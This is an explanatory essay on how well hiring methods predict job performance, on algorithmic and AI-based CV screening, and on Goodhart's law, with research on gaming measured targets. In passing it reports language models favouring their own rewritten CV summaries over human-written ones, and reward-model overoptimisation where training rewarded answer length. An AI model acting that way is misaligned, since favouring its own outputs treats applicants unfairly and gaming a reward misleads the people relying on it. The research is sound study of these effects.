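For more than twenty years, the standard summary of what works in hiring was a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) that most methods predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had believed. The table gives correlations with overall job performance from their follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). In about nine settings out of ten, the correlation should be higher than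 the figure in the last column.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Questionnaire about past experience, scored by what predicted performance | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
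| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks everyone the same questions and scores the answers by a fixed guide. If a firm hired the half of its applicants who scored highest, about 64 per cent of those hired would be above-average performers, under the same bell-curve assumption. With unstructured interviews, the figure would be about 56 per cent.

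Both columns contain corrected correlations. Researchers usually correct for unreliable ratings by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. An observed 0.30 becomes 0.42 if two supervisors' ratings correlate at 0.52, but only 0.37 if they correlate at 0.65. The corrected figure estimates how well a test would predict perfectly consistent ratings, which could still be wrong.

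The dispute concerns another correction. A firm can compare test scores with performance only for people it employs, and if it hired them for their high scores, those scores will vary less than applicants' do. This is called range restriction, and it lowers the correlation. The usual correction is

corrected r = Ur / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

where U is the spread of applicants' scores divided by the spread of employees' scores. With r at 0.30 and U at 1.5, the result is 0.43. If U is 1, the correlation stays at 0.30.

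Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier reviews took U from studies that tested applicants and followed up those who were hired, and applied it to all the studies. But about 80 per cent of the studies tested people already in the job, most of whom had been hired on some other basis. Their scores would usually vary nearly as much as applicants' scores, so the correction made the tests look better than they were.

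Some psychologists think the revision goes too far the other way. Most of the evidence on ability tests comes from one US government test, whose manual reports the spread of scores in each group of workers. Critics say those figures show real range restriction among people already in the job, and that Sackett's team assumed it was negligible. Sackett and colleagues replied to criticism by Oh and colleagues in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023). They support the correction when the necessary information exists, but they think it usually doesn't and that severe restriction is uncommon in such studies. Fine (2025) gives them some indirect support. At two large financial institutions, one assessment was about as valid for consumers who were applying as for existing customers, though none of these people were applying for jobs. The argument about ability tests remains open.

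Even by the older estimates, the best single method accounts for less than 30 per cent of the variation in rated performance. Firms can do better by combining methods, preferably with a fixed formula. Across all combinations of five common methods, Sackett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.51 using the older estimates.

The revision also changes a long-standing argument about fairness. On average, Black applicants score 0.79 standard deviations lower than White applicants on ability tests and 0.23 lower in structured interviews. If scores in both groups followed bell curves with the same spread, a cut-off that passed 20 per cent of White applicants would pass about 5 per cent of Black applicants on the ability test and 14 per cent in the interview. Psychologists used to think that giving ability tests less weight would make selection much less accurate.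 *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* re-examines that belief using the lower estimates.

These results don't show which quality a firm's interview measures. *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* (2023) argues that an interview is a method that can assess almost any skill or trait. The 0.42 is an average over interviews about patience, technical knowledge and much else, so a firm can't assume its own questions will do as well.

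### From a CV to a score

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) studies how a Fortune 500 company chose which applicants to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The data cover 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019. Recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants after reading their applications, and about 90 per cent of the interviews still didn't lead to a hire.

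The researchers built a conventional screening program and tested it on the company's records. It works like this:

1. The inputs are facts from the application, such as degrees, work history, whether an employee referred the applicant, and the applicant's race and gender. The program knows whether a university is highly ranked, but not which university it is.
2. The target variable is whether an applicant who gets an interview is then hired.
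3. The program learns from the 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, and gives each later applicant a score, which is their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed.
4. The cut-off depends on the number of places. The program picks the highest scorers until it has as many people as the recruiters interviewed.

After every 100 applicants, the program adds the new results to its data and recalculates the weights. When the first version was given one interviewee whom the company hired and one whom it didn't, it ranked the hired one higher 64 per cent of the time.

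### Three targets from the same files

Li and colleagues describe two other targets that developers commonly use. Some train their programs to predict whether a recruiter will offer an interview. Others predict hiring but count everyone who wasn't interviewed as a failure. Suppose a firm has had applications from 100 theatre graduates and 100 business graduates. It interviewed 5 of the theatre graduates and hired 2, and it interviewed 40 of the business graduates and hired 4. The targets give very different impressions of the two groups:

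| Target | Theatre graduates | Business graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Got an interview | 5% | 40% |
| Hired, counting those not interviewed as failures | 2% | 4% |
| Hired, among those interviewed | 40% | 10% |

The first two targets favour business graduates because recruiters favoured them. Under both targets, a recruiter's decision not to meet someone counts as evidence that the person was unsuitable.

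Amazon built and later abandoned a CV-screening tool that marked applicants down if their CV contained the word "women", as in "captain of women's crew team". As early as the 1980s, a British medical school wrote a program to sort applications, based on its earlier admissions decisions. According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), the program discriminated against women and people from immigrant backgrounds, apparently because the staff had done so. An audit of another CV-screening program found that the two things it favoured most were being called Jared and having played lacrosse at high school.

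A target that doesn't come from recruiters can also disadvantage a group. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of defining a good employee as someone who is rarely late. If poorer people live further from work and depend on unreliable buses, the program will give them lower scores, even if they do the job better than their punctual colleagues.

The third target in the table has a different weakness. The 40 per cent for theatre graduates is based on five people, and recruiters may have picked the five best. A cautious firm might ignore such a small sample, but then it would never learn more about theatre graduates.

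### Giving unfamiliar applicants a chance

Li and colleagues therefore built a second program that gives applicants credit for being hard to predict. In simplified form,

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty about that prediction.

Suppose one applicant resembles hundreds of earlier interviewees and has a predicted chance of 0.20 with an uncertainty of 0.02. Another has an unusual background, a predicted chance of 0.15 and an uncertainty of 0.06. Adding twice the uncertainty to each chance gives the first applicant a score of 0.24 and the second 0.27, so the second gets the interview. If people with that background do badly, the program's predictions for them will fall, and their bonus for uncertainty will shrink as the program gathers more data on them.

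| Who chooses | Hired after interview | Black or Hispanic | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Conventional program | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Program that values uncertainty | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

The last two columns describe the people chosen for an interview. Both programs roughly tripled the hiring rate, but the conventional one cut the share of Black and Hispanic applicants by more than half, while the other more than doubled it.

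The hiring rates for the programs are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the programs chose. The researchers inferred how those people would have done from similar applicants who did get interviews. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had seen something in an application that wasn't in the data. The researchers could check this because the company assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters were good at spotting strong applicants, the people chosen by the strict ones should have done better in interviews, but they did not.

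A small change to the target again made a difference. When the researchers trained the programs to predict job offers instead of hires, the Black and Hispanic share of applicants chosen by the conventional program fell below 2 per cent. A hire, unlike an offer, requires the applicant to accept, so when the programs predicted hires, a brilliant applicant who was likely to get better offers elsewhere could score lower than a merely good one who would accept.

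Removing race, ethnicity and gender from the second program's inputs cut the Black and Hispanic share from 24 to 14 per cent, which was still above the recruiters' figure. The hiring rate fell only slightly.

### Whether the people hired did the job well

In this research, an applicant counts as high quality if the company offered them a job and they accepted. Interviewers graded candidates on technical skill, communication and "cultural fit", then voted. A program that predicts those votes well could prevent many wasted interviews, but it would also learn any prejudice in the voting. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their results show whether software can improve a firm's decisions by the firm's own standards.

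The researchers would have liked to train the programs on later performance, but only 296 of nearly 49,000 applicants in the earlier period had a performance rating, on a scale with just three levels. That was too few to train a good model, so they checked whether the existing scores were related to ratings and promotions. People whom recruiters would have favoured were, if anything, less likely to get a top rating or a promotion. The programs' scores tended to correlate positively with top ratings, and some of these correlations were statistically significant. Scores from the versions trained on job offers did not correlate with promotion.

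This evidence is encouraging but limited. With 296 people, an observed correlation of 0.10 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.01 to 0.21. Everyone with a rating had passed the CV stage and several interviews, so range restriction is probably severe. The study provides strong evidence that the programs were better than recruiters at predicting whom the company would hire, but much weaker evidence that those people were better at the work.

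### Personality from games, profiles and video

Some screening tools try to infer a trait that is supposed to matter in many jobs, instead of predicting one company's decisions. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, compare four tools by what they use and what they assume:

| Tool | Data | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Hiretual | CVs, professional and social media profiles | Profiles show who fits a job |
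| Codility | Coding exercises | Test performance reflects job skill |
| Pymetrics | Games played by applicants and current workers | Gameplay predicts success at work |
| Humantic | CVs, LinkedIn and Twitter profiles | Personality predicts fit |

Codility's assumption is the easiest to accept for a programming job, because the test resembles the work. The others require more steps of inference. Even a good personality questionnaire predicts job performance rather weakly. In the revised figures from Sackett and colleagues, general measures of conscientiousness correlate with performance at 0.21, and those of extraversion at 0.11. If a program's estimate of conscientiousness correlates with the real trait at 0.5, and the trait is the only link between the estimate and performance, the estimate would correlate with performance at about 0.1.

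These tools may also give unstable results. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022) tested Humantic AI and a rival, Crystal, on the profiles of real job applicants. Both tools gave substantially different personality scores depending on whether they used a person's CV or LinkedIn profile, which the companies treat as interchangeable. Crystal also frequently gave different scores to the same CV in different file formats.

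Stable scores would also need to be valid. Hickman, Tay and Woo (2019) applied a ready-made program that infers personality from language to video interviews, and compared its scores with the interviewees' self-ratings and observers' ratings. They found no evidence of validity for extraversion or conscientiousness, and the correlations for neuroticism were in the opposite direction to what theory predicts.

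Programs built for interviews have done better. In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, Hickman, Bosch and colleagues trained models on words, voice and behaviour in three sets of mock interviews with 1,073 people in total. SIOP's *Research Brief of Hickman et al.'s (2022) Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* reports some evidence of validity for models trained on observers' ratings of personality. Such a model may mostly measure how people come across in an interview, which is useful for hiring salespeople but perhaps less so for hiring payroll clerks. Because mock interviews don't lead to jobs, they can't show whether the scores predict job performance.

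Companies that sell these assessments reply that they follow established methods. HireVue, which sells assessments based on video interviews and games, had a psychologist audit them to compare its methods with best practice in the field (Landers, 2021). In *Independent audit affirms the scientific foundation of HireVue assessments* (2021), the company's chief psychologist, Nathan Mondragon, says that its algorithms depend on a proper analysis of each job and on tests for unequal effects on different groups. HireVue staff also wrote most of *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, a study of how the company scores interviews. Job analysis is an advantage over inferring a general personality from a CV, but the firm buying the tool still needs to know how well the scores predict performance in its own jobs, preferably from someone other than the seller.

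### Whether teamwork has a true score

Some critics think that traits such as teamwork and creativity don't suit this kind of scoring at all, however carefully someone designs it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A score assumes that each person has a true amount of the trait, which stays the same across times and settings.
2. It therefore treats differences between settings as error.
3. What counts as good teamwork depends on the job and on the colleagues, who partly work out its meaning together.
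4. So some of those differences are real, and there may be no single true amount for the score to estimate.

They also see a harm to the applicant's dignity. Suppose a man describes how his team divided the work when several people fell ill during the pandemic. In a conversation, the interviewer could ask what he learned, and he could correct a misunderstanding. If software scores his recording 62 for teamwork, neither can happen, and the employer may never watch the video.

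The critics accept that their argument applies to older questionnaires as well as AI. It is persuasive against a general teamwork score meant to hold for any job, but less so if a firm says what it needs, such as someone who will take over a colleague's files without being asked, and assesses that. The value of an open conversation is also uncertain, since unstructured interviews correlate with performance roughly half as strongly as structured ones. Hickman argues in Virginia Tech's *AI algorithms can add objectivity in assessing job applicants* that automated interviews could be more consistent and fairer, and could let more people present themselves than a process that relies on CVs.

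The instability of the personality tools is a problem on either view, because the file format of a CV doesn't change the applicant's personality, whereas someone's teamwork may really differ between a hospital and a bank.

### Language models that grade CVs

An employer can now ask a general-purpose language model to grade each CV from 1 to 10 against a job description. The firm doesn't need a target variable from its own records, so the model isn't trained to copy the firm's past choices. But the firm has to define a good applicant in the instructions. If it asks only for "the best candidates", the grades will depend on associations the model learned from text that nobody at the firm chose.

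A firm can easily test stability by submitting the same CV several times, in different formats and with its sections in a different order. Cut-offs need a separate check. Lyu and Thompson tested AI judges that graded work rather than CVs, and different judges accepted from 3 to 98 per cent of the same responses. If models differ as much over CVs, a rule such as "interview everyone who gets at least 7" could select almost everybody with one model and almost nobody with another. Interviewing the 20 highest scorers would avoid this, because it depends only on how applicants rank.

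Finding out whether the grades predict performance takes much longer. The firm would have to hire some people with low grades and hide everyone's grades from the supervisors who later rate their work, because a supervisor who knows someone got a 9 may rate them more kindly. If the true correlation were 0.20, the firm would need about 194 new employees for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Few small firms could do that alone. Sackett and colleagues said in 2023 that they did not yet have enough evidence to compare AI-based tools with older methods.

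### What the law requires

Sloane and colleagues criticise audits that check only whether a tool favours one race or gender, because such audits don't test whether the tool's basic assumption is sound. New York City requires annual bias audits of some hiring software. A program that chose applicants at random would be useless for hiring, but it would probably do well in such an audit because it would select about the same share of every group.

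Under American discrimination law, an employer may have to show that a selection method is related to the job if it rejects one group at a much higher rate than another. Gottfredson says this kind of rule increased the demand for good measures of performance. But the rule applies only when the gap between groups is large enough, so an employer doesn't have to justify a useless test that rejects all groups at similar rates.

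*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, concerns who is responsible when an employer uses a screening tool built by another company. Derek Mobley says that Workday's software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In 2024 the judge let him proceed against Workday as an agent of the employers that used its software, and in May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated or whether its recommendations were valid.

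The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers must declare how accurate such a system is. They must also state their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure, which is close to requiring an operationalisation. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. The Act doesn't set a minimum correlation with job performance, so a developer could report accuracy in predicting recruiters' decisions without showing that the people the recruiters chose did the job well.

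## What happens when the measure becomes a target

A hiring score that predicted performance well among past applicants may stop doing so once new applicants find out what it rewards. Goodhart's law describes this loss, which begins when people act on the number. Flattening is a separate problem, although the two often occur together. A firm that gives applicants A and C the same total of 18 points despite their very different grades loses information even if neither applicant has heard of the score.

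Losing information by reducing a concept to one number and distorting that number by targeting it are separate problems, and either can happen without the other. If a statistician averages the health of a whole country and never shares the result, the average omits a great deal, but nobody behaves differently because of it. A child who holds a thermometer against a radiator to get a day off school makes the reading false, even though temperature is a single quantity that one number can fully describe.

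When a measure becomes a target, people can neglect whatever it omits without lowering their score. If a firm pays payroll clerks by the number of files they handle, a clerk who spends time training new colleagues earns less. Including training in the score would only partly solve this. An extra point on any equally weighted component raises the total by the same amount, so people have a reason to work on whichever is easiest to raise.

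### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In 1975, Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, wrote a paper on British monetary policy. Economists had found stable statistical relationships between the money supply and other quantities, and the authorities hoped to use them to steer the economy. Goodhart observed that such a relationship "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

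The American psychologist Donald Campbell saw the same problem in social statistics. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) reports that Campbell noted it first and Goodhart noted it independently. Under Campbell's law, the more people use an indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. On this view, a school that teaches to the test makes its scores less informative and its teaching worse.

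The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities. It is catchier than the other two but too strong, since a measure can become less useful when it is made a target and still be worth using.

### High scores and luck

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can operate at once.

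Regressional Goodhart doesn't require anyone to change their behaviour. It arises whenever someone picks the highest scorers on an imperfect measure, because a very high score usually reflects some good luck as well as high quality. Suppose an applicant's score is

M = Q + e

where Q is their quality and e is a random error, such as an easy set of interview questions. Both have a mean of zero, they are independent, and they follow the same bell curve. Among applicants who score 3, quality and error add up to 3. Nothing in the sum distinguishes one from the other, so on average each must account for half:

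E(Q | M = 3) = E(e | M = 3) = 3 / 2 = 1.5

The firm should therefore expect someone who scores 3 points above the mean to be only 1.5 points above it in quality. If quality and error follow bell curves with different variances, the rule becomes

expected quality = M × variance of Q / (variance of Q + variance of e).

The score is still useful. Suppose quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, and the firm hires the highest scorer out of 100 applicants. On average, that person will score about 3.5 and have a quality of about 1.8. The best applicant's quality would average about 2.5, and that of an applicant picked at random would average zero.

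*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI systems, treats this as the easiest variant to overcome, because a firm can use Bayes' rule to correct its expectations. The correction can change how applicants rank. If one applicant scores 3 in a single interview with an error variance of 1, and another scores 2.4 on a series of work samples with an error variance of 0.25, their expected qualities are 1.5 and 1.92, so the firm should prefer the second applicant despite the lower score.

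The size of the problem depends on how the metric's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors follow a bell curve. But if huge errors are common enough relative to exceptional quality, then among the very highest scorers, quality can fall as scores rise. Suppose a program reads 10,000 CVs and in ten of them mistakes the year of graduation for years of experience. It would credit those ten applicants with about 2,000 years of experience each and probably give them the top ten scores, even though they would be ordinary applicants on average.

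### When the relationship itself changes

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a measure outside the range in which anyone has checked it. Among patients with high blood pressure, those with lower readings tend to be healthier. If a clinic earned a bonus for every further drop, its doctors might prescribe so much medication that patients became dizzy and fell. A straight line fitted to readings between 120 and 180 would not predict this harm. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where the original data were too limited to reveal the true relationship from cases where the relationship is different at the extremes. In both cases, the firm or clinic can't simply correct for luck, because its data come from the ordinary range.

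Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a measure that was only indirectly related to the goal. For example, clerks who take a voluntary evening course might make fewer mistakes because careful people tend to sign up. If their firm makes the course compulsory, attendance will rise to 100 per cent, but the number of mistakes may not change. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from training AI models. Longer answers may tend to be better because they contain more information, but rewarding length can produce longer answers that are no better.

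Adversarial Goodhart involves people with goals of their own. In a well-known story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A hospital could face a milder version of this problem if it offered extra nursing to the patients with the highest number of chronic conditions. Doctors would have a reason to record every minor complaint, since that could help their own patients qualify. Their motives might be excellent, but the count would partly reflect how each doctor filled in the forms.

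### Work that nobody counts

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the effect of omitted tasks in a 1991 paper on pay. In a simplified version of their model, a clerk divides his effort between handling files, f, and helping colleagues, h. The firm can count files but has no way to measure help. It pays a wage w plus a bonus of b per file, and the clerk finds both kinds of work equally tiring, so his payoff is

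w + bf − C(f + h)

where C is the cost to him of his total effort. Moving an hour from helping to filing leaves C the same and earns him more, so under any bonus above zero he stops helping altogether. If the firm badly needs both, it may do best to offer no bonus. A clerk on a fixed wage who is willing to do a reasonable amount of work has no reason to refuse to split his time as his manager asks.

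A bonus for the measured part of a job can draw effort away from the rest, which may explain why many employers pay fixed salaries even when they could measure some of the work. But this effect depends on the tasks competing for the same effort. If helping colleagues also made a clerk faster at his own files, a bonus for files could lead him to do more of both.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result about a system that optimises an incomplete goal. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The person tells the system to maximise a score that counts only some of the attributes.

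A small example shows what happens. Suppose a clinic has 10 units of staff time to divide between first appointments, a, and follow-up care, b. The value to patients is

U = ln a + ln b, with a + b = 10

where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of either kind of care is worth less than the last. The clinic's target counts only first appointments.

| First appointments (a) | Follow-up care (b) | Value to patients (U) |
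|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The clinic does better on the target in each successive row. Patients benefit at first, because the clinic began with too few first appointments. After (5, 5) they become worse off, slowly at first and then very fast. Someone who checked the target only while the clinic moved from 2 to 5 first appointments would have concluded that the target was excellent.

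Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this pattern holds for any fixed score that omits at least one attribute, and for any method of optimising it. If the system continues for long enough, it will push the value to the person below any level they care to name. The guarantee requires two conditions:

1. Changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Formally, for every level u, the set of possible states with a value of at least u is compact, which means closed and bounded.
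2. An omitted attribute can fall low enough to do serious harm.

Condition 1 holds, for example, when each attribute adds separately to value and to cost, its marginal cost never gets close to zero, and the value gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

The theorem's conclusion depends on these conditions. If the clinic's value were a + b, shifting time between the two kinds of care would always leave it at 10. If the law required at least one unit of follow-up care, U could never fall below ln 9 + ln 1, or about 2.20. The theorem also concerns what happens eventually, so a clinic can't use it to determine whether its present target is already doing harm.

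A person who can keep changing the score can avoid this harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that counting whichever attributes matter most at the moment guarantees further improvement, as long as the system wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to react. The clinic in the example would count first appointments at (2, 8) and stop at (5, 5), where an extra unit of either kind of care is worth the same.

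### Waiting times in English hospitals

In the early 2000s, the government set maximum waiting times for English hospitals, published star ratings for them and threatened the jobs of managers who failed. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004.

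Some of the reported improvement was not real. Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96 per cent of emergency patients staying no longer than the four-hour limit, but only 77 per cent of patients in an independent survey reported a stay that short. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them in time. Ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" their recorded times.

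Bristol Eye Hospital had a target for new patients' first appointments but none for follow-ups. It met the target by delaying and cancelling follow-ups, and at least 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result.

Later research was more favourable to the targets. Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but didn't enforce targets in the same way. They concluded in 2010 that the English targets had shortened waits for planned treatment without drawing effort away from less closely monitored care or leaving patients in worse health when they went home. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated that the four-hour limit in emergency departments cut affected patients' time there by about 20 minutes and reduced deaths among them by about 14 per cent. The limit also made doctors admit more patients to hospital, which raised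 costs, but the researchers thought the shorter waits explained the fall in deaths.

A fall in deaths is strong evidence, because hospitals can't easily fake it and it wasn't part of the target. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that resources are already stretched. Health spending was rising quickly in these years, and some hospitals had probably been badly organised. If the clinic's staff time rose from 10 units to 13 and all the extra time went to first appointments, the value to patients would rise from 3.22 to ln 8 + ln 5, or 3.69, even though the target didn't cover follow-up care.

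National averages could also improve while individual hospitals did serious harm. Bevan and Hood's evidence shows that gaming happened and injured people, but the later studies suggest that the gaming did not cancel out the benefits.

### Applications written by AI

In hiring, a measure can fail within months if a new tool makes it easy to fake. On Freelancer.com, people bid for short jobs by naming a price and writing a proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the site introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023.

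The researchers had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly for how well it was tailored to the job. Before ChatGPT, applicants spent about a minute and a half on average reading the job post and writing, and the same person wrote a more tailored proposal when they spent longer. At that time, a score one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering their bid by $25.67, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. By the spring and summer of 2024, the figure had fallen to $14.85.

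Employers had good reason to care less about tailoring. Among the people they hired before ChatGPT, each extra point of tailoring was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. In 2024 the estimate was almost exactly zero, and precise enough to rule out a link as strong as the old one. The time applicants spent on their proposals still predicted good work, but employers couldn't see how long they had spent. Among applicants who used the site's AI tool, those who spent the longest sent less tailored proposals than those who spent little time.

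The average tailoring score rose from 5.2 to 7.5, and the standard deviation rose from 3.0 to 4.6. Because the scores became more spread out, flattening can't explain why the differences between proposals no longer helped employers predict who would do the job well.

Galdin and Silbert also built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. Employers would hire people in the top fifth for ability 19 per cent less often, and people in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. These are simulated effects, not observed changes in hiring. Employers would also end up better off by less than 1 per cent, because lower wages would make up for hiring less able people.

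Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs on the same site around the launch of the writing tool. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which were which. Applicants who still wrote careful letters themselves therefore lost much of the benefit.

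Employers turned to reputation instead, and the correlation between replies and an applicant's record on the site rose by 22 per cent. A track record is harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers don't have one. Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of people hired, wages or the number of jobs completed, though they warn that long-term effects could differ. Their finding is compatible with the simulation, because employers can fill the same number of jobs with less suitable people.

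*Labor market signals* (2026) also concludes that language models make cover letters less informative. The models improved weaker applicants' letters most, but mainly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight, so these applicants got no more interviews. However, the economist Bo Cowgill, discussing his research in Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, says that AI can make it either harder or easier to tell skilled people from unskilled people, depending on the conditions. It might become easier, for example, if AI helps an expert explain a good idea clearly but only polishes a novice's bad one.

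### AI on both sides

Employers now also use language models to read applications, which gives applicants something new to optimise. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) used 2,245 CVs that people wrote before such tools were common. They had several models rewrite the opening summary of each CV, leaving the facts unchanged, then asked each model to choose between its own version and the human one.

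After the researchers adjusted for measurable features of the writing, the larger models chose their own version over the human one roughly 84 to 91 per cent of the time, a gap of 67 to 82 percentage points. Three of the models did so even when human judges preferred the human one. In a simulated shortlist for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own summaries.

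The preference was weaker and less consistent when a model compared its own text with another model's. GPT-4o favoured summaries by DeepSeek-V3 over its own. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut its bias against human writing from 82 to 61 points, and letting two small models outvote it cut the bias to 30. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures may not hold for the ones employers use now. As long as any such preference remains, applicants can gain by matching the employer's software without becoming any better at the job.

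Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, ask when an employer should stop reading reports that applicants can inflate. In their model, an employer can see credentials and work history but has to infer other qualities from these reports. Some applicants can inflate their reports more easily than others, and this ability has nothing to do with the job.

In the model, the usefulness of applicants' reports depends on how much applicants differ in their ability to exaggerate. Suppose two people with the same credentials have true skills of 6 and 4. If AI lets each of them exaggerate by 3 points, they report 9 and 7, and the employer still learns who is better. If the stronger one can exaggerate by only 1 point and the weaker one by 8, they report 7 and 12, and the weaker one looks better. Qian and Yu prove that as these differences grow without limit, the benefit of using reports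 shrinks to zero under any hiring rule. The employer then does best to choose on credentials alone.

Reports keep some value while the differences are still limited. The best simple rule Qian and Yu find is to admit people with strong credentials directly and let some of the others qualify through a demanding report. They also point out that an employer may keep asking everyone for elaborate applications that no longer affect who gets hired, because the work falls on the applicants.

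The proof assumes that among people with the same credentials, skill at inflating reports is unrelated to skill at the job. Qian and Yu acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker writers and weaker applicants most, which may not fit that assumption. But employers on Freelancer.com did give more weight to reputation, as the model predicts.

### When adapting to a score is useful

People who respond to a score are not always gaming it. An applicant who learns that a firm tests spreadsheet skills might respond by learning to use spreadsheets, which is what the firm wants. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan have worked out when a scoring rule can encourage this kind of effort. An invented example shows the idea. An applicant for a payroll job can prepare for a test and an interview in three ways, and each hour adds these points:

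| Activity | Test | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Practising payroll work | 2 | 2 |
| Memorising leaked test answers | 3 | 0 |
| Rehearsing stock phrases | 0 | 3 |

If the firm counts only the test, memorising is the best use of an hour. If it counts both measures equally, practice adds 2 points to the average and each shortcut adds only 1.5, so the applicant practises. Any weight on the test between one-third and two-thirds leads to the same choice. The weights in a score therefore influence what applicants do, as well as how the firm ranks them.

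Now suppose each shortcut adds 5 points an hour. Half an hour of memorising and half an hour of rehearsing would add 2.5 points to both results, more than an hour of practice adds to either. No choice of weights can then make practice worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, in general, a score can encourage an activity only if no other mix of activities achieves the same results with less effort. If a more complicated rule that rewards higher results can encourage the activity, a weighted sum can too.

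An AI writing tool can produce in seconds the same cover letter an applicant would write after reading the job description carefully, so an employer can't get applicants to read it carefully by giving the letter more weight.

### People who adopt the score as their goal

Everyone described so far knows the difference between the score and what they want. Nguyen's *Value Capture* is about people who lose sight of that difference. Value capture happens when someone with rich or still unformed values encounters a simplified version of them in their surroundings, usually a number, and that version comes to dominate their decisions.

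Nguyen tells the story of a relative who went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore step counters. The friends refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. Even as a measure of exercise, a step count leaves out the pleasure of paddling a canoe or playing in a team.

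Someone who wants to feel healthier can use a daily step target as a guide, ask after a few months whether they feel any better, and drop the target if they don't. Value capture occurs when the person never does this review, or judges the result by the number of steps.

Nguyen's main example comes from Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's research on American law schools. Before the magazine *US News & World Report* began ranking the schools, applicants had to think about whether they wanted a career in, say, research, corporate law or activism. Afterwards, most aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them. Many schools also gave up distinctive missions such as serving poor communities. Nguyen thinks the administrators were mostly responding to incentives, because a lower rank meant fewer donations and applicants. Many students, however, had come to care about the ranking itself.

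The Human Development Index came with a long report explaining that the index grossly simplified quality of life. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to raise their rank, although no reward depended on it.

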